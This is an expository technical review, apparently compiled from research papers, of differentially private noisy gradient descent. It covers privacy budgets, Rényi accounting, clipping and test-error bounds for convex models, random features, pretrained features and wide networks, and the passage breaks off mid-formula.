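# Privacy and test error in differentially private training of neural networks: when noisy gradient descent still learns

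## How noisy gradient descent works and what sets its privacy budget

Differentially private training adds random noise while fitting a machine-learning model, such as a neural network, so that the finished model reveals very little about any single example in its training data. Its obvious uses involve sensitive data, such as medical records or bank transactions. Ordinary training offers no such protection. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system.

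To train a neural network, a program adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network fits the training examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes small steps the other way. Noise in the gradient makes training harder because it sends part of every step in a useless direction. Test error, the share of new examples that the network misclassifies, shows whether it learns despite the noise.

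### What ε and δ guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one example. A randomised training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output of A is the trained network, and S can be any property of it, such as completing a certain sentence with Anna's phone number. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so Anna's presence in the data can neither raise nor lower the chance of S by much. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy.

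Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, explains the privacy guarantee using the example of a person deciding whether to hand over a record. If δ is ignored, including the record changes the chance that the output is bad for that person by a factor of at most e^ε. Seeing the model also changes an attacker's odds that the record was in the data by at most the same factor, even if the attacker already knows every other example.

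For ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure can end up at most 73% sure, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. For ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and the same attackers could reach 99.97% and 97%. So ε = 1 substantially limits what anyone can conclude, while the guarantee at ε = 8, taken literally, allows near certainty.

Values like 8 are still common in practice. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, rates ε ≤ 1 as a strong formal guarantee, ε ≤ 10 as reasonable for many applications, and anything above 10 as weak or no guarantee on its own. It describes the target of 10 as widely used but undocumented, so the middle tier is based less on the arithmetic above than on custom and the fact that the budget is an upper limit on leakage, which real attacks may not reach.

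The other number, δ, is a small probability exempt from the e^ε limit. Mironov distinguishes a mild failure, in which privacy degrades a little with probability δ, from a harsh one, in which the secret is revealed completely. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. To exclude that, the standard advice is to set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Abadi and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For MNIST, 1/n is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, so their δ was below 1/n, but not by much.

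### The update rules

Noisy gradient descent, or DP-GD, changes ordinary gradient descent in one place. At step t it computes the gradient of the average loss L over all n training examples, adds a fresh vector b_t of Gaussian noise, and moves the weights w against the sum:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η(∇L(w_t) + b_t), with b_t ~ N(0, σ_b² I).

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Noisy gradient descent adds independent privacy noise with standard deviation σ_b to every coordinate of the gradient.

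The required σ_b depends on how much one example can change the gradient. The sensitivity Δ is the greatest Euclidean distance between the gradients of two neighbouring datasets at the same weights. Privacy depends on the ratio z = σ_b/Δ, called the noise multiplier. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, describe an attacker who knows the gradients of all the other examples and subtracts them from the noisy total. Without noise, this would recover the missing gradient exactly. With noise, the remainder is either noise alone or noise plus one example's contribution. In the worst case, that contribution has length Δ, and after rescaling the attacker has to distinguish a Gaussian centred on 0 from one centred on 1/z, both with standard deviation 1. At z = 50 the two curves nearly coincide.

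For a neural network nothing limits Δ in advance, because one odd example can have a gradient of almost any length. Abadi and colleagues dealt with this in the algorithm that became the standard method of private training, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step runs as follows:

1. Put each training example into the batch independently with probability q, so that the batch B_t holds qn examples on average.
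2. Compute the gradient g_i of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip it: replace g_i by g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C). A gradient no longer than the limit C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC in every coordinate, divide by qn, and take a step of learning rate η against the result.

Clipping caps the sensitivity. Privacy requires clipping each example's gradient before averaging, since otherwise a single long gradient could dominate the sum. Engineers also clip gradients for numerical stability, for which clipping the average is usually enough.

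A large C adds more noise, because the noise scales with C, but a small C makes clipping distort the direction of the step. Suppose one example's gradient has length 10 and four others have length 1 in the opposite direction. The sum of all five points in the first gradient's direction with length 6, but after clipping at C = 1 it points in the opposite direction with length 3. Abadi and colleagues, who explain this tradeoff, suggest as a rule of thumb setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training.

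The sensitivity bound from clipping also depends on what it means for two datasets to "differ in one example". Ertan and van Dijk list three conventions. Under add/remove, one dataset has an extra example. Under zero-out, a blank record with zero gradient replaces the example, which keeps n fixed. In both cases the sum of clipped gradients can shift by at most C. Under substitution, a different example replaces the original, and the sum can shift by up to 2C because the two gradients can each have length C and point in opposite directions.

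Batch sampling reduces the computation in each step and also makes the step more private, since an example that is not in a step's batch cannot influence that step, and an attacker does not know which batches included it. The size of this privacy gain is easier to see once we have the budget for training without sampling.

### From one noisy step to a whole training run

Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0 and a finite ε. However wide the noise, there is no limit to how much likelier an output far out in one tail can be under one dataset than under its neighbour. A single noisy step instead satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and combining these curves over thousands of steps soon gets unwieldy. Mironov's Rényi differential privacy avoids this by tracking Rényi divergence during training and converting to (ε, δ) once, at the end.

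That quantity is the Rényi divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q and an order λ > 1 it is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ−1) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ],

with natural logarithms throughout. P and Q are the distributions of the output on two neighbouring datasets, so P(x)/Q(x) is the factor by which one example changes the probability of output x. The divergence averages a power of that factor, and a higher λ gives more weight to the rare outputs that betray most. As λ goes to infinity only the worst output counts, which brings back ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

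Start with one step. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so only the direction in which the example shifts the gradient matters, and the comparison is between two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation σ_b whose centres lie Δ apart. Completing the square in the integral gives E[(P/Q)^λ] = exp(λ(λ−1)Δ²/(2σ_b²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ−1 leaves

D_λ = λΔ²/(2σ_b²) = λ/(2z²).

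Over T steps these divergences add. Mironov proved that they do so even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as happens in training, where the noisy weights after one step determine the gradient at the next. The total is at most λρ, with

ρ = T/(2z²).

T noisy steps with multiplier z use as much of the privacy budget as a single step with multiplier z/√T. For example, a thousand steps at z = 50 use as much as one step at z = 1.6. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, a 2026 draft, formalizes this framework, including the addition rule and the Gaussian step, in a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference in a proof.

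The conversion to (ε, δ) rests on an inequality for any set S of outputs. If S has probability Q under one dataset, then under its neighbour it has probability at most (e^{λρ}Q)^{1−1/λ}. Either that bound is no larger than δ, in which case δ already covers it, or e^{λρ}Q exceeds δ^{λ/(λ−1)}, and then a line of algebra shows that the bound is at most Q times e^{λρ} · δ^{−1/(λ−1)}. Both cases satisfy the definition with

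ε = ρλ + log(1/δ)/(λ−1).

Every λ above 1 gives a valid ε, so one may pick the smallest. Raising λ increases the term ρλ and reduces the other. Setting the derivative to zero, ρ = log(1/δ)/(λ−1)², gives λ = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/ρ), and putting this back in gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)).

Bun and Steinke (2016) had already stated this closed form in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, for a closely related definition that bounds the Rényi divergence of every order λ by ρλ.

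Now some numbers, for δ = 10⁻⁵, where log(1/δ) is about 11.5:

| Steps T | Noise multiplier z | ρ | Best λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Training for a thousand steps at a noise multiplier of 50 gives ε of about 3.2. Doubling the steps raises ε to 4.7, and halving the noise instead raises it to 6.9. Most of ε here comes from the square-root term, so doubling the steps, which doubles ρ, multiplies ε by a little over √2. Halving the noise quadruples ρ and slightly more than doubles ε.

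The convention for neighbouring datasets matters just as much. A clipped run with ε = 3.2 under add/remove has ε = 6.9 under substitution, even though the training is identical, because substitution doubles the sensitivity and so halves the noise multiplier to 25. The tiers in *How to DP-fy ML* are defined for add/remove or zero-out, so comparing a substitution figure with them makes a run look less private than it is.

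Abadi and colleagues give an example with sampling rate q = 0.01, noise multiplier 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accounting method, a forerunner of Mironov's, gives ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. If every step used the full dataset with the same noise multiplier, the formula above would give ε of about 432.

That comparison flatters sampling, because the noise is not equally harmful in the two runs. DP-SGD averages over only n/100 examples, so the noise on its averaged gradient has standard deviation 4C/(n/100), or 400C/n. Full-batch training with that much noise has a multiplier of 400, and the formula then gives ε = 1.23. At equal noise on the averaged gradient, then, the two budgets are almost the same, and what sampling has saved is 99% of the computation. This is no accident of the numbers. Abadi and colleagues proved that a noise multiplier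 of

c · q√(T log(1/δ))/ε

suffices for some constant c, provided that ε is below a constant times q²T. Dividing by q gives the noise on the averaged gradient, up to the factor C/n, and q drops out. Within that range, results about full-batch DP-GD carry some weight for DP-SGD too, which matters because most of the proofs concern DP-GD.

The theorem assumes that each example enters each batch independently. Abadi and colleagues made this assumption to simplify the analysis, but in practice they shuffled the data and divided it into batches. Ertan and van Dijk find that most implementations still shuffle the data but report the privacy budget for independent sampling.

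### The price of extra steps

In ordinary training, extra steps cost only computing time. In private training they also use up the budget. A fixed ε and δ determine ρ, and the noise multiplier must then be

z = √(T/(2ρ)),

so the noise in each step has to grow as the square root of the number of steps. The run with ε = 3.2 needs a multiplier of 50 for 1,000 steps, 100 for 4,000 and 500 for 100,000. A tighter budget raises all of these: at 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 8 requires a multiplier of about 22 and ε = 1 about 155.

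One might hope that many noisy steps average out. Suppose that over T steps the useful part of the gradient, in some direction, has average size g. It moves the weights by ηTg in that direction. The privacy noise moves them too, by a random amount with standard deviation η√T·σ_b, because independent draws partly cancel. If σ_b stayed constant, the useful movement would grow as T and the random movement only as √T, and long training would drown out the noise. But with the budget fixed, σ_b equals Δ√(T/(2ρ)), and the random movement grows as T as well. The ratio of useful to random movement comes to

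g√(2ρ)/Δ,

and T has disappeared from it.

More steps therefore help only if they raise g, the average useful gradient. They may do so early in training, because a network that starts from very small weights can have tiny gradients that grow over the first steps. Later, gradients usually shrink as the training loss falls, so g drops and each further step lowers the ratio. This makes early stopping, which ends training at a chosen step before the training loss has converged, attractive in private training. More data helps more reliably, because with clipping the sensitivity of the average gradient is C/n under zero-out, so doubling the number of examples doubles the ratio at the same ε.

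This rough calculation ignores the fact that a network's gradient depends on its weights, and therefore on the noise that earlier steps added to them. The proofs for small networks address whether this feedback hurts or helps.

### Data with a known signal

To work out how large g is, we need to know which part of the data is worth learning. Photographs do not come with that information, so theorists use artificial data in which the useful part is known. The later privacy proofs build on the version of this data in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), although the network in that paper is trained without privacy noise.

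Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input made of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch is yμ, the label times a fixed signal vector μ. The other is the data noise ξ, a random Gaussian vector that does not depend on the label. The noise has standard deviation σ_p in every direction perpendicular to μ and is zero along μ, so the two patches are always perpendicular. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of cars, where the wheel is the signal and the background is data noise.

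The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two patches. The vector ξ has d entries with squares of about σ_p² each, so its length is close to σ_p√d when d is large, and

SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d).

With a signal of length 1, σ_p = 0.1 and d = 2,500, the data noise has length 5 and the SNR is 0.2. A classifier that uses only the direction μ makes no errors at any SNR above zero, but training may find a different classifier.

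When d is much larger than n, the data-noise vectors ξ_i of the n training examples are nearly orthogonal to one another. Adding them up, each multiplied by its label, gives a weight vector that classifies every training example correctly. Its inner product with ξ_i is about y_i σ_p² d, plus a random contribution of order σ_p²√(nd) from the other n−1 examples, which is smaller by a factor of √(d/n). This classifier has memorised the data noise. Its training loss is small, but its test error is near one half because the data noise in a new example is unrelated to any of these vectors.

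Gradient descent on such data moves the weights toward both the signal μ and the data-noise vectors ξ_i. Every training example contributes the same μ, so these contributions add up, but each ξ_i appears in only one example, with weight 1/n. A larger n therefore favours learning the signal, while longer data-noise vectors favour memorisation. Cao and colleagues proved that, for their network, training switches sharply from learning the signal to memorising the data noise as the SNR falls.

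Their small convolutional network has m filters for each of the two classes. Each filter is a weight vector of length d. The network multiplies each filter with both patches, so it doesn't matter which patch holds the signal. It then passes each product through an activation function that turns negative values into zero, averages the results for each class, and predicts the class with the larger average.

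Data noise and privacy noise are easy to confuse because both are Gaussian and the literature calls both "noise". Data noise, with standard deviation σ_p, is part of the inputs. Each training example keeps the same ξ_i at every step, so the network can memorise it. Noisy gradient descent adds privacy noise, with standard deviation σ_b, to the gradient, drawing it afresh at every step and independently of the examples. The network cannot memorise this noise, which only moves the weights at random. The SNR depends on σ_p but not on σ_b, so increasing the privacy noise lowers ε without changing the SNR.

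The two do meet in the sensitivity. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, train on this data without clipping and bound the sensitivity from the data model instead. Their activation function has a slope of at most 1, so one example contributes a gradient of length at most (‖μ‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nm) to any one filter. Adding up over all 2m filters and T steps, with a high-probability bound on ‖ξ‖, they arrive at what amounts to

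ρ = T(2‖μ‖² + 3σ_p²d)/(σ_b² n² m).

Doubling both the signal and the data noise leaves the SNR unchanged but quadruples ρ, unless σ_b also doubles. Strengthening only the signal raises the SNR, which lets the network learn more, but it also raises ρ, because an unclipped gradient with more signal reveals more about the example it was computed from.

Leaving out clipping also weakens the guarantee. Standard differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those with an extreme example, and clipped training achieves this without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Ding and colleagues, who do not clip either, state that their guarantee holds with high probability over data drawn from the model. Shi and colleagues add the small probability of an unusually long ξ to δ, which restricts their guarantee in much the same way.

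Because one formula contains T, σ_b, n and the lengths of the two patches, we can ask precisely which combinations of signal strength, noise scale and number of steps give both a low test error and a small ε.

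## Error bounds for convex losses and for networks with fixed features

The oldest error bounds for private training assume almost nothing about the data, but they require a convex loss, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Linear and logistic regression have losses that are convex in their weights. So does a neural network when training changes only its last layer, because the earlier layers then turn each input into a fixed list of features. When training changes the features too, the loss is no longer convex, and error bounds need different proofs.

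### The classical rate

Let p be the number of trained weights. The usual measure of what privacy costs is the excess risk, which is the test loss of the private model minus that of a reference model, here the best one available. Suppose the weights must stay in a region of diameter R, and no example's gradient in that region is longer than G. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, trace the standard result to two papers. In 2014 Bassily, Smith and Thakurta bounded the excess training loss, and in 2019 Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Thakurta bounded the expected excess test loss by a quantity of order

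GR · (1/√n + √(p log(1/δ))/(nε)).

The 1/√n term is the error from learning on a finite sample and would be present without privacy. Privacy adds the other term. For a linear model, p equals the input dimension d, so researchers often write the rate with √d.

The factor √p comes from the length of the noise vector, which is about σ_b√p in p dimensions, while the gradient itself is never longer than G. The textbook convergence proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones. In each step the gradient reduces this distance by an amount that, thanks to convexity, is at least 2η times the current gap in training loss. The squared length of the noisy gradient, on average at most G² + pσ_b², adds η² times itself. Summing over T steps shows that the average gap is at most

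R²/(2ηT) + η(G² + pσ_b²)/2,

and the best learning rate brings this down to R√((G² + pσ_b²)/T). With a fixed budget, σ_b² equals G²T/(2ρn²), because the average gradient has sensitivity G/n under zero-out. The noise then contributes GR√(p/(2ρ))/n, and T has dropped out, as it did in the rough calculation for a single direction. For small ε, ρ is about ε²/(4 log(1/δ)), which gives the classical privacy term up to a factor of √2.

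CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has a training set of n = 50,000. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and all constants set to one, the privacy term is about 0.07 for a million weights and about 2.1 for a billion. The slope of the loss is at most G and no two points in the region are further apart than R, so with GR = 1 the loss varies by at most 1 over the region. A bound of 2.1 therefore holds for any weights in the region, including untrained ones. The privacy term reaches 1, which makes the bound uninformative, at about 217 million weights. It exceeds 1/√n much earlier, at about 4,300 weights.

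A worst-case bound holds for every dataset consistent with G and R. This is useful for a convex model with a million weights, because we can bound the error due to privacy without looking at the data. No algorithm can improve the rate for all convex problems, because a matching lower bound shows that every private algorithm incurs error of this order on some of them. Neither bound predicts the error on a particular dataset, so a bound of 2.1 is not evidence that private training of a model with a billion weights will fail.

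The effect of the noise depends on how many directions matter for the task. Suppose the noise leaves an error of standard deviation s in each of the p weights. If the task is to estimate a list of p averages, the error in every coordinate matters, and the total squared error is ps². If the task is to predict a label from the inner product of the weights with a feature vector of length 1, the noise adds an error of standard deviation s to the prediction, however large p is.

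For models that predict from one inner product, Song, Steinke, Thakkar and Thakurta in 2021 replaced the number of parameters p in the bound with the smaller of the sample size n and the number of dimensions the features span. Such bounds can still be uninformative for wide networks. Bombari and Mondelli calculate that in the model they study, even a favourable reading of them gives an excess risk of order 1/ε, which at ε = 1 is no better than always predicting zero.

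### Random features and spare examples

The belief that more weights mean more harmful noise has had practical consequences. Some engineers reduce the number of weights they train privately, and others have had better results from larger models. Bombari and Mondelli address the question in a model where p can grow while the data stay the same, the random-features model

f(x) = φ(Vx)ᵀw.

In this two-layer network, V is a fixed p × d matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. The function φ, for example tanh, acts on each entry of Vx. Training fits only the p weights w, starting from zero, with squared loss.

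Their theorem assumes that labels are bounded and that inputs are scaled to length √d and spread over all d directions, with non-negligible variation in each. The activation function must have a linear component but no constant or quadratic one, a condition met by every nonlinear odd function with a linear component. For n training examples, the number of weights must be at least of order n², and n must be much larger than d and much smaller than d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples fall within this range, since its d is about 3,000 and d^(3/2) is about 164,000.

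In that range the test error of ordinary gradient descent on this model hardly changes with n. A linear rule has d coefficients, so somewhat more than d examples are enough to determine it. The next simplest patterns, products of two input coordinates, number about d²/2, and the model cannot learn them from far fewer examples than that. Earlier work on random features found that test error plateaus in this way whenever n lies well between d^l and d^(l+1) for a whole number l, provided that p is much larger than n.

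Extra examples do help with privacy. The sensitivity of the averaged gradient falls as 1/n, so the examples beyond the first few multiples of d reduce the noise without being needed for the linear rule. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the test loss of DP-GD differs from that of ordinary gradient descent, with high probability, by at most the order of

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)),

leaving out logarithms. The number of weights does not appear. All three terms go to zero as the problem grows, even if ε shrinks too, as long as ε stays well above d/n. This is what "privacy for free" means in the title.

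The proof depends on three choices, which also show how to tune such a model:

| Setting | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping limit C | √p · log² n | slightly above the usual gradient length, so clipping almost never happens |
| Training time ηT | d · log² n / p | long enough to learn the linear rule, too short for much else |
| Noise multiplier z | √(8T log(1/δ))/ε | keeps the run within the budget (ε, δ) |

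An example's gradient is twice its prediction error times its feature vector, whose length is of order √p. The clipping limit therefore has to grow as √p, and the noise grows with it. But the training time shrinks as p grows, because gradient descent learns the d linear directions that dominate the features at a speed proportional to p/d. It fits the remaining directions at a speed of about p/n, so stopping at a time a little above d/p captures the linear rule before most of the slower fitting happens.

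With these choices, the effect of the noise on a prediction does not depend on the number of weights, p. At a fixed privacy budget, the noise moves each weight by a random amount of order C·ηT/(nε), which is d/(√p·nε). A new example has a feature vector of length about √p, so its prediction shifts by about d/(nε). Quadrupling p doubles both the clipping limit and the length of the feature vector but cuts the training time to a quarter, so the shift stays the same. It is about 1/ε when n = d and about 0.06/ε at the size of CIFAR-10.

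Bombari and Mondelli show that clipping has no effect. They treat training as a continuous process, the limit of very small learning rates, and split its path into the path of noiseless gradient descent and a random part due to the noise. With high probability, each part contributes at most a multiple of log n to any example's prediction error at any time. The clipping limit allows for errors of log² n, so the private run follows the same path as an unclipped one. The privacy guarantee does not depend on this result, and Bombari and Mondelli point out that it holds for neighbouring datasets that differ by an arbitrary example, unlike the unclipped guarantees of Shi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues.

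The noise multiplier in the table is about twice what the Rényi divergence formula gives for small ε, so the budget is somewhat conservative. The sensitivity used is 2C/n, which is the value for substituting one example.

The result is asymptotic and gives no useful number for a real dataset. With constants set to one and logarithms ignored, the three terms for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.55. The full theorem multiplies the privacy term by log⁵ n, which is about 150,000 for n = 50,000. The theorem does establish how the error due to privacy scales, and in particular that it need not grow with p.

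Privacy is also "free" only relative to a modest baseline. DP-GD matches ordinary gradient descent on the plateau, where ordinary gradient descent has learned little beyond the linear part of the target. As n approaches the end of a plateau, the error of ordinary gradient descent drops sharply, and Bombari and Mondelli leave open whether DP-GD improves at the same rate.

Their simulations agree with the predicted scaling. They trained random-features models on 2,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension 100, labelled by the sign of one fixed linear function, at ε = 4. As p grew, the test loss of ordinary gradient descent peaked near p = n, where the model can only just fit all the training labels. The loss of DP-GD fell steadily and levelled off close to the non-private value. The best number of steps fell as p rose, and the loss curves for different p coincided when plotted against ηTp/d. One could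 therefore tune a small model and carry its settings over to a large one.

In a search over clipping limits and numbers of steps at p = 40,000, training failed when both were large, which added too much noise, and when both were small, which left the model almost untrained. A clipping limit far above √p adds noise for no benefit. A small clipping limit with many steps worked well because the longer training made up for the smaller steps. Engineers have likewise found that a wide range of clipping limits gives nearly the best accuracy.

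The experiment on width used an ordinary two-layer network instead of the random-features model. Both layers were trained on 50,000 MNIST digits at ε = 1, with the clipping limit and number of steps chosen separately for each width. Test accuracy rose between about 10⁴ and 10⁵ weights, then stayed level up to 10⁷ while the classical privacy term grew tenfold, from about 0.02 to 0.2. At a fixed width of 1,000, the gap between private and ordinary training narrowed as the number of training examples increased.

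The theorem does not cover these experiments, because both use more than d^(3/2) examples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so d^(3/2) is about 22,000, and the training set has 50,000 examples. In the simulation, d^(3/2) is 1,000 and there are 2,000 examples. Both sample sizes are still between d and d², where Bombari and Mondelli expect their result to hold, though they have not proved it for samples this large. The MNIST network also learns its features, so that experiment is evidence against a general penalty for width but does not test the proof.

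### Training the last layer of a pre-trained network

Random features are chosen without using the data. A network pretrained on public data can supply much better features, and often does in practice. Only the last layer then has to be trained on the private examples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, ask what property of such features would remove the dependence on dimension.

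The analysis starts from neural collapse, a pattern that earlier researchers observed late in the training of deep classifiers. The last-layer features of all examples in a class move towards a single point, and the points for the different classes end up equally far apart. For two classes, one can rotate the features so that these ideal points are e₁ and −e₁, where e₁ is a vector of length 1 along the first axis. A real feature x deviates from its ideal point by a vector v, and the feature-shift parameter β is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of v. Since v has p coordinates, its length can be as large as β√p, which may be large even when β is small.

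One step of noisy gradient descent from zero is enough here. Up to a constant factor, the step adds up the features multiplied by their labels, which gives about n·e₁, and then adds privacy noise. No feature is longer than √(1 + β²p), so this is the sensitivity and the noise has a standard deviation of √((1 + β²p)/(2ρ)) per coordinate. When the trained classifier meets a new feature, which may be just as long, the noise changes its output by an amount of standard deviation at most (1 + β²p)/√(2ρ), while the useful part of the output is about n. Wang and colleagues arrive at a misclassification error of at most

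exp(−n²ρ/(2(1 + β²p)²)) + exp(−n/(8(β⁴p² + β²p/3))),

if the deviations are random and symmetric around zero. The first term comes from the privacy noise and the second from chance in the sample. If β is at most 1/√p, then β²p is at most 1 and the dimension no longer matters.

In that case, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, where ρ is about 0.021, the bound gives an error below one in 10,000 with only 30 examples if the features are perfect. If β²p = 1, it takes about 100 examples, however large p is. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of 1/error, whereas in the classical convex bounds it grows as a power of 1/error. This bound also applies directly to the share of wrong answers, rather than to the loss that training minimises. The improvement comes entirely from the data, which form two tight, well-separated clusters.

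Wang and colleagues measured the shift β in real features by running CIFAR-10 through two networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They scaled the features to length 1 and used the average feature of each class as its ideal point. The median β was about 0.10 for the better network, a Vision Transformer, and about 0.20 for the older ResNet-50. The transformer produces 768 features, so the threshold 1/√p is 0.036, and even this network is outside the dimension-free range. If β were 0.10 for every example, the two-class bound would require about 4,500 examples for an error of one in 10,000, and about 440,000 if the dimension were ten times as large.

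The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. It is calculated as if every coordinate of v were as large as the largest one, which would give the transformer's features a typical deviation of length 2.8. The true deviations are smaller, because two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart. The features were also not in the ideal arrangement, in which ten classes are equally spaced and have pairwise cosines of −1/9. The measured median cosines were 0.08 for the transformer and 0.11 for ResNet-50.

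Small perturbations can restore the dependence on dimension, and they hurt private training more than ordinary training:

- **Random noise in the test features.** Each coordinate of the perturbation multiplies the privacy noise in the matching weight. The products partly cancel, but their sum still grows as √p times the size of the perturbation, so trouble starts at a shift of 1/√p.
- **An adversary who alters the test features.** Someone who chooses the sign of every change to match the noise in the weights prevents this cancellation. The sum then grows as p, and the tolerable shift falls to 1/p, or about 0.0013 for 768 features.
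- **The same offset added to every training feature.** With balanced classes the offset cancels in the first gradient, so ordinary training does not notice it. But it makes each feature longer, which raises the sensitivity and with it the noise. With unbalanced classes it no longer cancels and distorts the gradient as well.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by training the transformer's last layer with noisy stochastic gradient descent at ε = 2. They varied the dimension by sampling some of the 768 features or copying all of them. Without perturbation, the accuracy of private training barely depended on the dimension. After they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to the test features, the accuracy of private training fell sharply as the dimension grew. Ordinary training also lost some accuracy, but the dimension had little effect on it.

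They suggest two remedies. The first is to subtract the average feature, which removes a common offset if the classes are balanced. The second is principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the features vary most and so removes most of the coordinates through which noise can enter. The condition β²p ≤ 1 then relaxes to roughly ββ₀p ≤ 1, where β₀ is the error in the estimated directions and shrinks with more public data to estimate them. In their experiment with perturbed features, keeping 10 directions worked best and keeping 100 did not help. But they computed these directions from the private features without adding noise, so the stated ε does not cover that step.

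### Exact loss curves for least squares

The actual loss may be lower than an upper bound. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the loss itself at every step of training for linear regression. The formula applies to a single pass through the data, in which each step uses one new example and adds Gaussian noise to its gradient. The loss is half the squared prediction error, with an optional penalty on large weights.

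When n and d are both large, the test loss of a single run stays close to a fixed curve. This curve is the sum of the loss of noiseless gradient descent on the whole population, the contribution from fluctuations due to using one example at a time, and the contribution from the privacy noise. Noise from earlier steps fades as later steps move the weights back towards the solution. The proof covers runs in which n is at most a constant times d log d.

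In the simplest case, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, a constant learning rate and no penalty, the equation of Lin and colleagues can be solved by hand. The test loss levels off at

(P_min + dησ_b²/4)/(1 − dη/2),

where P_min is the lowest possible loss. The term dησ_b²/4 is due to privacy noise, and the denominator to sampling one example at a time. With dη = 0.5 and σ_b = 1, privacy noise adds about 0.17 to the final loss. Halving the learning rate reduces this to about 0.07, but the run then takes about twice as long to get there. In simulations with d = 1,000 and n = 1,500, single runs followed the predicted curves closely, and a higher σ_b raised the loss both during training and at its final level.

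Lin and colleagues do not clip the gradients, which are unbounded in least squares, so they cannot use the usual calculation from sensitivity. Instead they approximate the distribution of the weights on each of two neighbouring datasets as Gaussian and compute the Rényi divergence between the two distributions. The datasets lead to different updates in exactly one step, and every later step shrinks the difference and adds more noise. An example used early is therefore better hidden in the final weights than one used at the end. Shuffling the data beforehand gives each example the same chance of being used early.

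The privacy loss depends on what the trainer releases. Lin and colleagues give separate formulas for releasing only the final weights, the weights at several chosen steps, or an average of those weights. Mironov's rule adds up the divergences of all steps, so its guarantee also covers every intermediate set of weights, which is more than a trainer needs when publishing only the final model. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, the privacy loss of the current weights rose early in the run and then levelled off.

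The privacy analysis is less secure than the loss curves. Lin and colleagues proved that the test loss of noisy gradient descent matches that of their approximation, but privacy depends on the whole distribution of the weights. They conjecture that the distributions also match, and support this with simulations. They also evaluated the privacy loss only for the pairs of examples in their simulated data that looked most revealing, which leaves out more extreme replacements.

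The same reservation applies to their comparison with clipping. At σ_b = 1.5, the unclipped run reached the lowest test loss, and its estimated privacy loss was lower than that of clipped runs with similar test loss. But the privacy figures for the clipped runs come from a theorem of Ye and Shokri that holds for all neighbouring datasets, while the unclipped estimate covers only selected pairs. This difference may account for part of the unclipped run's apparent advantage.

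### How wide a network may be under privacy

A very wide network can behave almost as if its features were fixed, even when all its layers are trained. Each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output is nearly a linear function of the change in the weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training serves as the feature vector. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which determines how such a network learns.

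There is little theory of this kind for private training of ordinary fully connected networks. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites bounds for smooth three-layer networks that hold only for an unusually strong scaling of the output. It was still open whether such bounds hold under the standard scaling, which divides the output by the square root of the width m.

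Their own results concern Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection carries a curve whose shape is learned in training, instead of a single number. The number of weights in a two-layer network of this type is proportional to md. Wang, Zhou and colleagues assume that the gradients at the start of training separate the two classes with a margin γ, meaning that some vector of length 1 in weight space has an inner product of at least γ with every example's gradient multiplied by that example's label.

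Without privacy, a width that grows as a power of log n suffices for a test loss of order 1/(γ⁴n), and the theorem allows any larger width. For DP-GD they obtain an average test loss over the run of order

√d/(γ⁴nε),

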